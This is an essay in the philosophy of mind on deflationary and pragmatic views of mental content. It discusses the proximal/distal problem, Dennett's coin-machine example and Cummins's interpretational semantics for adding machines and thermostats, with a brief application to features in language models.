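# Deflationary and pragmatic views of proximal and distal content

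## Which link in the causal chain is a state about?

A mental representation is an inner state that is about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain much of what brains do, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now use the same vocabulary. Philosophers have long tried to explain how a physical state comes to be about one thing and not another, and deflationary and pragmatic views grew out of the difficulties they met. On these views, the facts about a state and its causes and history do not settle what it represents, which depends partly on a choice made by whoever interprets or explains the system. One difficulty is that a state that responds to something in the world also responds to everything that lies between the two.

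### From a cow to a neural state

Someone sees a cow in sunlight. The cow's hide reflects part of the light into the person's eye. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the hide and the illumination. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar gives the example of a white object in dim light, which can send the eye light of the same intensity as a grey object in bright light. The eye focuses this light into a pattern on the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at its back. Signals then pass along the optic nerve and through several stages of processing until a certain group of neurons in the brain fires. Suppose these neurons fire fairly reliably when this person sees a cow, and call their firing R.

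R is a vehicle, the physical state that carries a content. The content is what R represents, and it determines when R is accurate or mistaken. The philosopher Frances Egan draws the same distinction in *How to Think about Mental Content*, between what gives a representation its causal powers and what gives it meaning. R's content is distal if R represents the cow, a cause further out in the world, and proximal if R represents the pattern on the retina, a cause near the system. The difference is one of degree, since the reflected light lies between the cow and the retina.

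R misrepresents when it fires and what it represents is absent or different. A horse in the mist may set R off, and whether that firing is a mistake depends on R's content. Assigning R a more proximal or more distal content changes which firings count as errors, but it doesn't change the neurons or what they do next.

### Why reliable causes do not choose a link

The simplest proposal, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts it. If cows reliably cause a state R, then R should be about cows. But when someone sees a cow, the cow causes R only by way of a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, and that pattern reliably causes R too. So do the light and the signals in the optic nerve. The proposal therefore doesn't determine which of these causes R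 represents, and the same problem recurs in more careful theories.

An obvious repair is to say that R is about only what causes it under normal conditions, with good light, a moderate distance and nothing in the way. This rules out the horse in the mist but not the retinal pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that even in perfect viewing conditions, a dog produces a retinal projection, and both the dog and the projection lead to the same inner state.

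Perhaps the content is the *best* cause, the one whose presence makes R most probable. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that this rule always favours the nearer link, and the reason is short enough to give. Write B for "R occurs", C for "a cow is there" and P for "the cow-shaped pattern is on the retina". Assume that the cow affects R only through the pattern, so that once the presence or absence of the pattern is known, the cow makes no further difference. Then

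Pr(B | C) = Pr(B | P) × Pr(P | C) + Pr(B | not-P) × Pr(not-P | C).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the chance of R with the pattern and the much smaller chance of R without it, so it must be less than Pr(B | P). Suppose the pattern triggers R 95 per cent of the time, R fires 1 per cent of the time without it, and a cow produces the pattern 90 per cent of the time. The probability of R is then 0.856 given a cow, compared with 0.95 given the pattern. The same arithmetic applies one step further in, at the optic nerve, and at each later stage.

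Reversing the rule, so that the content is whatever is most probable *given* R, helps with distance. The content can then be the cow, because a cow seen from different sides produces many different retinal patterns, each less probable than the cow. But the reversed rule cannot exclude horses. "A cow or a horse in the mist" is never less probable than "a cow", so R might as well have the wider content, and then the horse no longer causes an error. This is called the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober tested eight basic rules of this kind, two of which turn out to be equivalent, along with 240 combinations of them. Some handle distance and others handle disjunctions, but none handles both. The requirements the rules had to meet were deliberately weak, so failing them is serious. The result applies only to theories that use probabilities and causal order alone, not to those that also use something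 else, such as a state's history.

One could also accept that R is about a near link in the causal chain, but this view has trouble accounting for errors. In the table, a cow is present only in the first row.

| What sets R off | Content: a cow is there | Content: a cow-shaped pattern is on the retina | Content: the cells just before R are firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow in good light | accurate | accurate | accurate |
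| A horse in the mist | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| A painted plywood cow | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| An electrode in the optic nerve | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
| An electrode on R's own neurons | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

If a state is about the last link in the causal chain, it can be wrong only when something interferes directly with the neurons or they misfire spontaneously. What people ordinarily call perceptual mistakes become correct reports about the nervous system. Roche and Sober allow that a few kinds of state might never be wrong, but mistakes are so common that a theory that rules them out altogether goes too far. The proximal reading is harder to dismiss for some very simple organisms. Fred Dretske, whose work on misrepresentation Garson discusses, considered a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet. If a bar magnet turns it the wrong way,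 we could say that it has misrepresented north or that it has correctly registered the magnetic field around it. Dretske thought there was no principled way to choose, because there is only one route from the world to the inner state.

Choosing the most distant cause does not help either, because the chain starts before the cow. A farmer opened a gate that morning, which also made R more likely, but nobody wants to say that R is about the farmer.

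### How far out, and under what description

A frog's snapping at a passing fly also raises the question of whether its visual state represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. These descriptions all apply to one object at one distance, so deciding how far out the content lies would not settle which is right. Garson uses the usual names for the two problems, "horizontal" for the choice of link and "vertical" for the choice of description. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, discusses alongside them W. V. O. Quine's case of a translator who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief temporal slice of one, all of which are in the same place.

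Questions about distance are easy to confuse with questions about description, and philosophers disagree about where the line falls. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and snap only at red insects. The potassium causes the redness, and the redness causes the toad's neural state, so being rich in potassium looks one link further out than being red, and Schulte treats the case as a problem about distance. Garson replies that both are properties of the same insect and that the problem is one of description. His reading seems better for keeping the questions apart, since one property of an object can cause another without being further away. A single case often raises both questions, and an argument that answers one may not answer the other. For example, good evidence that R is about something beyond the retina would not show whether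 R represents a cow or merely a large patched animal.

### Fixing the link, or giving up the search

Content realists hold that a state has its content regardless of the theorist's purposes, and they have looked for the fact that fixes it. On Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, a state R is about cows if other things trigger R only because cows do, and not the other way round. Schulte appeals to perceptual constancy, the capacity to keep track of a stable property while the retinal input varies, as when paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. He takes the content to be the distal cause common to all the varying inputs. Dretske appeals to learning history and holds that R represents what it acquired the function of indicating during training. Neander appeals to biological function and holds that R represents what the mechanism that produces it evolved to respond to.

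Realists have not agreed on any of these. Deflationists usually argue that since no theory has succeeded, there must be no fact to find, which Neander calls the argument from despair. This inference is weak on its own. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's latest book, objects that being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on anyone's interests. Those who give up the search therefore need to explain what people are doing when they ascribe content, and they have offered four quite different explanations.

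Robert Cummins makes the content of computational states relative to an interpretation. On his account, a computing system represents a domain when an interpretation maps the system's states onto that domain and the system simulates the domain under that mapping. He calls this s-representation and distinguishes it from the aboutness of thoughts. The same physical states can simulate more than one domain under different interpretations, and his account does not require any one of them to be the domain the system really represents. But an interpretation fails if the system's steps do not match anything in the domain.

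For Daniel Dennett, the best interpretation of a whole system determines content, and there is no deeper fact behind it. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two pictures of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective internal matter, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is more like whether they have style or talent. The patterns in behaviour that support an interpretation are real, so Dennett does not treat interpretation as free invention. But where two different interpretations do equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* summarises his view, there is no fact of the matter about what the individual believes. At the gate, "cow" is probably a better interpretation than "cow-shaped pattern", because it makes better sense of what the person does, such as talking about milk and keeping the dog on its lead. Further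 inspection of R could not overturn that interpretation.

Egan holds that content is a gloss, an informal description that accompanies a scientific theory without being part of it. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan explains that the theory describes the causal process and the environment in which it normally runs, including the correlation between R and cows. The word "represents" is added afterwards, for a purpose. Someone explaining how the person gets safely across the field may gloss R as "cow", and someone studying how the visual pathway treats its input may prefer a gloss in terms of the retina. R is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. This is a form of content pragmatism, the view that ascriptions of content depend on explanatory purposes rather than on a privileged relation between mind and world. Egan remains a realist about vehicles, and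 Mace and Roskies call this combination uneasy in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*.

The most drastic option is to deny that there is any content. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that psychology should classify states by their internal structure, because the causes of behaviour are inside the head, whereas content depends on history and surroundings. He later changed his mind on several of these questions, and Neander observes that thoroughgoing eliminativists are hard to find. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a more limited version. They accept that biological function ties inner states to the world but deny that this tie amounts to content. Mann and Pain (2022) examine their objection in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. On this kind of view, causes explain both why the horse in the mist sets off R and why the person says "cow", and the person makes a mistake without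 R misrepresenting anything.

Philosophers dispute whether Egan's position is stable or slides into this last one. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if deflationists are right, they have given a reason to regard some cognition as contentless. Neander similarly argues that a pragmatist who thinks content is not real differs from an eliminativist mainly in being willing to keep talking about it. She also worries about circularity. If explanatory aims decide which content to ascribe, the content of those aims must itself be explained, since they are mental states too. A pragmatist can restrict the view to the inner states that cognitive science posits and give a different account for whole people. Neander grants that this is consistent, but the pragmatist still has to provide that other account.

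### The longer chain in a language model

A language model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For each token the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses the final ones to predict the next token. As training on a very large body of text improves these predictions, the model picks up token statistics, the patterns of which tokens tend to occur with which. Researchers look inside the model for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that they treat as units and label, often with the name of something in the world. The causal chain behind a feature labeled "cow" is longer than the one in the visual case. People saw cows, or heard about them, and wrote about them. Their writing became training text and then tokens, and training on those tokens shaped the activations that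 now respond to new ones. The tokens are the proximal candidates for the feature's content, and the animal is several links further back. Unlike the light from a cow's hide, a sentence about a cow already has a meaning, which it gets from the people who write and read it, and it may be false. A feature that responds to such sentences could be about the words, about what people say of cows, or about cows.

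## A coin machine: Dennett on content with no deeper fact behind it

A vending machine that checks coins has a far shorter causal chain than a language model. Someone inserts a coin, a sensor measures it, and the machine enters a state that releases a can. Dennett used such a machine to argue about content in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) and discussed it at greater length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). "Intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness. He explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that he wanted a mechanism so simple that nobody would disagree over what to say about it.

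### From the United States to Panama

Dennett's example is the part of a coin machine that American engineers built to accept US quarters. He calls it a "two-bitser", from the old slang for twenty-five cents. A quarter normally puts the device into a physical state, Q, whose content we would naturally describe as "a US quarter is here". But the device sometimes rejects a good quarter, and certain worthless metal discs, which we can call Ks, put it into Q as reliably as quarters do. The same laws of physics explain why quarters and Ks produce Q, and those laws don't determine which case is a mistake. If Ks became common, the owners would pay for a better sensor and forgers would make better fakes, until further improvements cost more than the fraud. Dennett thinks the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-Ks, only because of the intentions of the people who design, own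 and use it.

Now someone ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine there. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. A person can tell the two coins apart by sight, but a standard vending machine can't. The device works exactly as before, but its job in Panama is to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. Q is therefore accurate when a quarter-balboa sets it off, and a US quarter now counts as a slug.

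Dennett asks how to interpret the device's first acceptance of a balboa. Suppose its counter stood at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and nobody resets it. Acceptance number 1,435,793 could be an old quarter-detector's mistake or a new balboa-detector's first success. Nothing inside the device, including the counter, settles which it is, because a device made to order for the Panamanian government could be physically identical. On Dennett's account, the answer depends on whether anyone selected the device for its new job. If the new owners chose it for its ability to detect balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, although people nearby may come to rely on the device and so give it a new function, perhaps without ever intending to. Dennett doesn't specify how many coins or days this takes.

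### A content that is almost never wrong

A quarter and a balboa would lie in the same slot, so moving the machine to Panama changes how we describe the cause but not how distant it is. Dennett does not discuss a nearer link in the causal chain, but his example easily extends to one. The sensor measures size and weight, and the device enters Q when the measurements fall within set limits. Q might therefore have the proximal content "something has passed my tests of size and weight". The table compares this content with the other two.

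| What sets off Q | Content: a US quarter is here | Content: a quarter-balboa is here | Content: something has passed my tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| A quarter-balboa | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| A slug of kind K | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
| A short circuit, with the slot empty | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

On the proximal reading, the device can be wrong only when it has a fault, as with the nearest links in the cow's causal chain. For the machine, though, this isn't absurd. A technician who calibrates the sensor with brass discs of known weight would count it as accurate when it accepted a disc within the limits, while an owner who found the same discs in the cash box would not count it as accurate.

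It is hard to find anything besides such purposes that could rule out the proximal content. Engineers change the tests when slugs get through, which would seem strange if Q's job were only to report that something had passed the tests, but this is a fact about what the engineers are trying to achieve. Q's effects don't rule it out either, because releasing a can for a slug is a loss to the owner and makes no difference to the machine. Adding a camera to inspect the faces of the coins would let the machine distinguish quarters from balboas, but then "something has passed my tests of size, weight and appearance" would fit just as well. Even the proximal content depends on a purpose, because a short circuit is a fault only if Q was supposed to depend on the tests.

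### Natural selection in the designer's place

Many philosophers would accept all of this for a machine. They hold that a machine's states are about things only in a derived sense, because of its makers and users, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right. Dennett lists Fodor, Putnam, Searle, Kripke, Burge and Dretske among his opponents. He answers that people are designed things too. Natural selection shaped bodies and brains that helped genes get copied, so it plays the role for us that engineers play for the machine. Dennett speaks figuratively of reading Mother Nature's mind, which means working out what selection favoured a trait for, even though selection has no foresight. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this as too radical when the biology was uncontested.

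The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. What a state represents depends on its function.
2. The functions of an organism's states depend on what natural selection favoured them for.
3. Natural selection had no intentions, and left no plans, that could decide between two accounts of a function that are equally well supported.
4. So where two such accounts are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right, and none about what the state represents.

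We could ask the two-bitser's manufacturer what it was made to do. Biologists have no one to ask, so they work more like archaeologists studying an unfamiliar artifact. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett describes the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Scholars took it to be a model of the planets' motions because the periods of its wheels would have made it a good one by the astronomy of the time. Biologists likewise ask what a trait would be good for, and often only one answer is any good. When two answers are equally good, an archaeologist can still imagine a lost blueprint that would settle the question, but a product of natural selection never had a blueprint.

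Dennett doubts that a blueprint would settle the matter anyway, or that a sentence written in the brain would, since that would be one more text to interpret. He once umpired a baseball game and, on a close play, signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he could not tell them. He decided that the word should count because he was a practised speaker and a novice at hand signals, but anyone else could have reasoned the same way. A brain scan that found both intentions, each in its proper place, would not have helped him decide.

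Dennett makes the same point about ordinary concepts with a story he does not vouch for. The Siamese supposedly had a word, "kat", for cats, when they had never seen or imagined any but Siamese cats. Then they met other breeds. Dennett asks whether "kat" had meant cats in general or only cats like theirs. If nothing in their use of the word had ever depended on the difference, he sees nothing that could make one answer correct. Meeting other breeds might lead them to decide, but their decision would not reveal what the word had meant before.

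### Quine's translator and the intentional stance

Dennett's claim that there is "no deeper fact" draws on Quine. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what the sentences mean. A translator who renders "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" can compensate elsewhere, for example by changing the translation of the word others render as "same". Quine held that no further fact, in the speakers' heads or anywhere else, makes one manual right. Dennett extends this from language to the interpretation of behaviour generally, and then to biological function.

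Dennett may not need Quine for this. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, rejects Quine's thesis about languages but accepts that thoughts can be indeterminate. Sentences have separately meaningful parts, which can help fix what each sentence means, and thoughts may lack such parts. A language could then be more determinate than the thoughts of its speakers. Dennett replied that this view had not occurred to him and that he had no opinion on it yet.

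If equally good interpretations leave nothing further to find out, it matters what makes an interpretation good. Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. *True Believers* compares this with two other strategies. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock whose insides they have never seen. Only the physical stance helps us predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

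The intentional stance can be a powerful way to predict behaviour. Mrs Gardner answers the phone and repeats what she hears, that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and wants her to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian physicist could reach the same prediction by tracking particles, but only through a vast calculation, and would miss the pattern, because countless other movements of fingers, vocal cords and wheels would have led to the same result. We can adopt the stance towards anything, but whether it works is an objective matter. We could credit a lectern with a wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but this would predict nothing new, since we already knew that it would stay put.

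The more connections a system has with its surroundings, the fewer interpretations will fit it. With different attachments, a simple thermostat could control the level of a water tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about heat. If it could also see people shivering, learn that it is in Winnipeg in December, and shop around for fuel, it would be much harder to imagine another setting where the same device would work. Dennett borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated decipherings are to both make sense. For a complex enough system, he says, one interpretation is best in practice, though never in principle. In Cummins's account, interpretations do not compete in this way.

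The predictive test has an awkward consequence for the two-bitser, which Dennett does not draw. Someone who takes Q to mean "a US quarter is here" will expect the device to reject slugs of kind K, but it accepts them, as someone who takes Q to mean "something has passed my tests" would expect. The proximal content is therefore better for predicting the device on its own. The distal content is useful for explaining what the owners do, such as paying for a new sensor.

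### Gaps in the evidence and gaps in the facts

Ruth Millikan also bases content on natural selection, and Dennett described their remaining differences as minor. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan says she thinks they matter. She objects to inferring that there is no fact of the matter when the evidence supports two answers equally. Two histories of a trait may fit all the evidence we could ever collect, but it does not follow that neither took place. Dennett's wording is open to this objection, because he writes that to the extent that there is no telling what a frog's environment of selection was, there is no fact about what its eye reports to its brain. The frog's ancestors lived somewhere and ate something, whether or not anyone can now find out what.

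Dennett gives a partial answer in his 1990 essay. He says that even a complete history of how a design came about would not settle what the design is good for, which is what interpretation depends on. This avoids confusing ignorance with indeterminacy, but it is hard to reconcile with his verdict about Panama, which depended on whether the new owners had in fact selected the device. If past selection can decide that case, it could decide others too, even where the history of selection is unknown.

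Millikan also denies that Quine's reasons carry over to natural selection. They depend on the view that each concept gets its meaning from inferential links to many others, so that a change in one translation can be offset by changes elsewhere. Selection involves no beliefs or inferences, so there is nothing to rearrange. A function can still be unclear, but this doesn't make other functions unclear. The peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. If selection had pulled a neural response towards carrying two slightly different kinds of information, its content would be equivocal between those two, but the rest of the brain would be unaffected. Millikan regards the indeterminacy as temporary and uninteresting when a trait passes from an old use to a new one, as the two-bitser does. Dennett gives it more weight, because selection for a new purpose needs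 earlier variation that had no settled meaning.

Selection may also settle the content of an organism's states, as only the owners' purposes could for the coin machine. Millikan argues that a frog's visual state is not about a shadow crossing the retina, because the shadow plays no direct part in the process that leads from a flick of the tongue to the next generation of frogs. Something nourishing does, though whether to describe it as a fly or as nutrition remains vague. This reason for preferring the distal content does not depend on what any observer wants to know. But Millikan counts only the causes that operate after the tongue moves. The shadow helps to cause the flick itself, so the argument persuades only those who already accept that a state's content comes from its successful use.

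Millikan also reverses the order of Dennett's stances, so that the intentional stance rests on the design stance. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, for Millikan, a run of sensible behaviour gives us reason to expect more of it only if something designed the creature to behave sensibly, and whether it was designed that way depends on its history.

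How much Dennett and Millikan disagree depends on which of two claims Dennett is making. Millikan notices that Dennett's 1990 essay reports Quine as holding that there *may* be no deeper facts, while a note adds that Dennett himself has argued that there *are* none. The weaker claim allows most thoughts to have a definite content, as Millikan believes. Dennett is close to this in *True Believers*, where he calls the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations practically negligible for human beings. He also says that it is an objective matter when and why no fact exists, and Millikan's realist could agree.

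### Error without a designer

Bennett agrees with Dennett that if no evidence could decide between two beliefs an animal might have, we should not suppose it has one rather than the other. He disagrees about the role of evolution. People ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection, so the ascriptions can't depend on assumptions about it. Bennett looks instead at how an animal behaves across many situations.

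Bennett's main tool is what he calls the unity condition. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, and that fully explains the behaviour, we have no reason to ascribe a belief to it. Another animal may run, climb or swim in response to various smells and sounds, and these episodes may have only one thing in common, which is that the behaviour tends to get it food. We then need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern at all, and this justifies ascribing thoughts about food. This also works as an argument against proximal content, since no single smell or patch in the visual field is common to all the episodes, though Bennett does not present it as one.

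The animal's other behaviour can also show when it is mistaken. Suppose it snaps at a piece of bark that the wind blows past it like a fly. If it also catches flies in other ways and otherwise ignores bark, we have grounds for saying it mistook the bark for a fly. If an animal's behaviour gives us no such grounds, Bennett is happy to say either that it correctly believed it was getting something small and dark or that we can't decide. The answer matters little as long as we can identify errors in other cases.

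By this standard the vending machine is a poor example. It is so simple that we can deny it ever makes errors and still hold that animals do. It also has no goal, since nothing it does brings coins into the slot, whereas a thermostat acts to change the temperature. Bennett also finds the analogy with evolution faulty. Natural selection concerns an animal's origins, whereas the Panamanian owners' wishes concern the machine's present use, so no individual animal could undergo the change the machine does. Dennett's later example of zoo frogs that live on food pellets does not remove this difficulty, because that change takes place over generations.

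Dennett replied that he had kept the machine simple on purpose, so that everyone could agree that no deep fact settles which of its acceptances are errors. Those who believe in deeper facts about people must then say which feature of the more complicated cases introduces a new principle, and he thinks they can't. He added that we never have to solve the problem of error, since in principle we could always settle for a physical description. We talk of errors where doing so is illuminating, and he thinks it is illuminating even for the machine, when we want to understand how its design improves. As for the unity condition, one theorist may see a unifying concept where another sees shorthand for a list of separate reflexes.

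That list is the proximal content in another form, with "this smell or that sound or that shape" in place of "food". But it covers only clues and movements already observed. Bennett argues that if the animal can learn, or has evolved many ways of getting food, we can expect it to dig for food in response to a clue we have never seen it use. Dennett accepts this and says he does not see how it differs from his own view. His test of predictive success then favours the distal content for a versatile animal, a result we had no reason to expect from the coin machine. However, the test applies to the animal as a whole, and a single state inside it may play no more varied a role than Q does.

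## An adding machine: Cummins on content relative to an interpretation

Robert Cummins starts with inner states, whereas Dennett starts with the behaviour of a whole animal and works inwards. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) asks what representation would have to be for computational theories of cognition, which treat thinking as the orderly manipulation of symbols, to be true and explain anything. He compares this to asking what space would have to be for general relativity to be true. He thinks it naive to ask what mental representation is in general, because everyday talk of beliefs, computer models of thinking and neuroscience may each use the notion for a different purpose.

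Cummins gives his answer in the book's eighth chapter, *Interpretational Semantics*. The notion of representation in computational theories comes from calculators and simple programs, so he looks for it there.

### How a machine manages to add

Addition relates numbers to numbers, but an adding machine contains no numbers, only buttons, a mechanism and a display. The machine literally turns a sequence of button presses into a display state. We can call the function from presses to displays g. If we press clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals, the display shows the shape "5".

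In Cummins's terms the machine *satisfies* g, because the inputs and outputs of g are states of the machine. It *instantiates* addition, because we can interpret those states as numbers in a way that turns g into addition. An interpretation I assigns a pair of numbers to each sequence of presses x, and a single number to each display state y. The machine is an adder if there is an I for which

g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y).

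The machine goes from x to y exactly when the numbers assigned to x add up to the number assigned to y. Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge with two towers and two spans. The lower span is g, which runs from presses to displays. The upper span is addition, which runs from pairs of numbers to sums, and the towers are the interpretation. Applying g to the presses and then interpreting the display gives the same number as interpreting the presses and then adding. Egan later used the adder in her own account.

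The display states need nothing more to represent numbers, and the shapes on the keys and display don't matter. Suppose someone muddles the wires behind the display so that 2 plus 3 now gives "8", and every other sum is scrambled just as consistently. The shape still means eight to us, but that state means five in the machine, as we could discover by looking for an interpretation that makes the equation true. We can call the wires crossed only because the states mean something in the machine apart from what the shapes mean to us. Cummins therefore thinks it more accurate to say that the machine represents numbers because it adds than the reverse.

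Cummins finds the same relation in a diagram of Galileo's. A vertical line stands for time and a horizontal line for speed, so area stands for distance. The diagram shows motion at a steady speed as a rectangle, and motion that speeds up evenly from rest as a right-angled triangle. Suppose two bodies travel for 4 seconds, one at a steady 10 metres per second and the other speeding up evenly from rest to 10 metres per second. The rectangle has an area of 40 and the triangle an area of 20, which are the distances in metres that the bodies travel. Euclid's theorem that the triangle is half the rectangle corresponds to a law about motion, and this correspondence is why the areas represent distances. Galileo also intended them to represent distances, but they would not have done so if the geometry had not matched the motion.

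This is s-representation, where the "s" stands for simulation. Cummins counts graphs, equations, economic models and the states of computers as examples.

### Why it doesn't matter what else the machine represents

Simulations can be better or worse, and Cummins thinks of misrepresentation as simulation that goes wrong, but not too badly. Suppose a programmer writes a program to play bridge and uses the symbol "K-clubs" for the king of clubs. If the program plays rather badly, we can say that it sometimes misrepresents the cards. If it plays hopelessly, nothing in it represents the king of clubs, even though an English speaker would read "K-clubs" that way. The fault may lie in the procedures that use the symbol, so the programmer might fix it without changing the symbol.

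How good a simulation is depends on what we compare it with, which Cummins calls its target (he later used the word in a different sense). A set of linear equations may fit one economy well and another poorly, and he thinks it would be a misunderstanding to ask which one they "really" represent. Similarly, Galileo's triangles represent moving bodies imperfectly, though they represent triangles perfectly.

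A critic will see the disjunction problem here, since every error about one thing can be reinterpreted as a truth about something else that the system simulates better. Cummins accepts this. A machine that simulates one function perfectly may simulate another imperfectly, and the imperfect simulation can be the one that explains what we wanted to understand. Adding machines no doubt simulate many functions besides addition, and nobody thinks this undermines the explanation of how they add.

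The same reasoning applies to near and distant causes, as a thermostat example with invented numbers can show. A metal strip bends as it warms and moves a pointer along a scale. The heating is on whenever the pointer is below 19.

| Time and circumstances | Pointer | Strip | Room | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00, after a still night | 16 | 16 °C | 16 °C | on |
| 09:00, the air has warmed faster than the strip | 18 | 18 °C | 20 °C | on |
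| 12:00, the sun is on the thermostat | 23 | 23 °C | 17 °C | off |
| 15:00, cloud | 20 | 20 °C | 20 °C | off |
| 18:00, a draught from an open door | 15 | 15 °C | 20 °C | on |

Let g be the function that maps each time to the pointer's position. If we interpret the position 16 as "the strip is at 16 °C", and so on up the scale, g matches the strip's temperature at all five times. If we interpret the same positions as temperatures of the room, g matches at only two of them and is off by 2.6 degrees on average. On the 1989 account, the pointer represents both temperatures, though at noon it misrepresents the room's by six degrees while representing the strip's correctly.

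Roche and Sober proved that a rule favouring the best cause always favours the nearer one, and here too the interpretation in terms of the strip fits better than the one in terms of the room. For Cummins, however, the fit determines only how good each simulation is, not what the content is. Someone who wants to know why the sitting room was cold at lunchtime needs the interpretation in terms of the room, because the six-degree error explains the cold. The strip's temperature explains why the switch opened, but on its own it doesn't show that anything went wrong.

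Cummins considers whether someone who thinks that a state represents whatever it covaries with could make the same move. Such a theorist could prefer an imperfect correlation with the room to a perfect one with the strip, because the room is what matters to the task of heating a house. Cummins has some sympathy with the idea, but he suspects that this kind of relativity is just what the theorist was trying to avoid. Covariance was appealing because it let us discover what a state represents by recording what goes with what. If we have to say first which task interests us, the correlations alone no longer settle what the state represents.

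Content can be relative to an interpretation without being up to the interpreter. The pointer matches the room's temperature to within 2.6 degrees on average, whether or not anyone cares about the room, and interpreting it as the height of the tide at Dover would fail. Our interests affect which successful interpretations we mention, but whether an interpretation succeeds depends on the world. Cummins's early view is in this respect less deflationary than it looks, since it holds that there are many facts about content where Dennett sometimes finds none.

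### The multiplier and Richard Nixon

Cummins admits that he has trouble limiting which interpretations count. The equation for the adder requires that some interpretation exist. If any assignment of numbers to states will do, the adding machine is also a multiplying machine, because we can interpret the display as the *product* of the two numbers on the buttons. When we enter 2 plus 2, the display shows "4", which is also 2 times 2. But when we enter 1 plus 3, it shows "4" again, and now we have to read it as 3. To know which number "4" means on a given occasion, we have to multiply the numbers on the buttons ourselves and ignore the display, so the machine is no use to us. Cummins calls this cheating.

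Requiring the interpretation to be an isomorphism, meaning that it preserves structure, would exclude the multiplier but not the function 2π(x + y). Addition and multiplication differ in structure. For example, multiplying by zero always gives zero, and no number behaves like that in addition. But we can still interpret the machine as computing 2π(x + y) if we read every display as 2π times the usual number, so the factor of 2π comes from the reader, not the machine.

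Cummins's remedy is to allow only *direct* interpretations, in which the system does the computing and the interpretation is relatively trivial. He admits that he cannot define directness. Forbidding interpretations that need a calculation would not be enough, because a big enough table of answers would remove the need to calculate. Nor would it be enough to require that the interpretation take account of the display, because it could do so in a token way, for instance by treating "5" as "no answer" and ignoring all other displays. Some legitimate interpretations are also difficult. A machine that adds in base 3 is still an adder, even though most people would find translating its display about as hard as adding. Cummins would like directness to depend on the complexity of the interpretation and not on the user's skill, but he offers no measure of complexity.

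Cummins ultimately assumes that the problem has a solution. He argues that the standard explanation of adding machines is correct and presupposes a non-trivial notion of interpretation, so there must be such a notion. This is a reasonable ground for ruling out the multiplier, but a poor one for thinking that the boundary between trivial and non-trivial interpretations doesn't depend on what people find easy to read, which is what a realist would want to know.

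The thermostat shows why directness matters. Suppose we replace its plain scale with a table on which a reading of 23 at noon in sunshine means that the room is at 17 °C, and a reading of 15 in a draught means that it is at 20 °C. Under that interpretation the pointer is never wrong about the room. The objection that the table has supplied the missing information is surely right, but it relies on directness. Without some such limit, we could eliminate errors about distant causes while still interpreting the pointer as representing the temperature of the room rather than the strip. But directness doesn't help us choose between the strip and the room, since reading the pointer as one temperature is no harder than reading it as the other.

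Cummins's other hard case concerns what a system can simulate. Imagine a function exactly like addition, except that its value is Richard Nixon whenever two numbers add up to 5, and it treats Nixon as 5 whenever he is an input. The adding machine fits this function too, if we interpret "5" as Nixon. Nothing would then constrain which contents we assign. Cummins replies that the display doesn't track what happens to Nixon, and that the only pattern linking the two is the function itself, which is cooked up. He says he is embarrassed to have no general account of what makes a target of simulation cooked up. The reply is also less secure than it sounds, because nothing happens to the number five either. Cummins needs a reason to think that addition is a proper thing to simulate and its Nixon variant isn't, but he relies on our finding this obvious.

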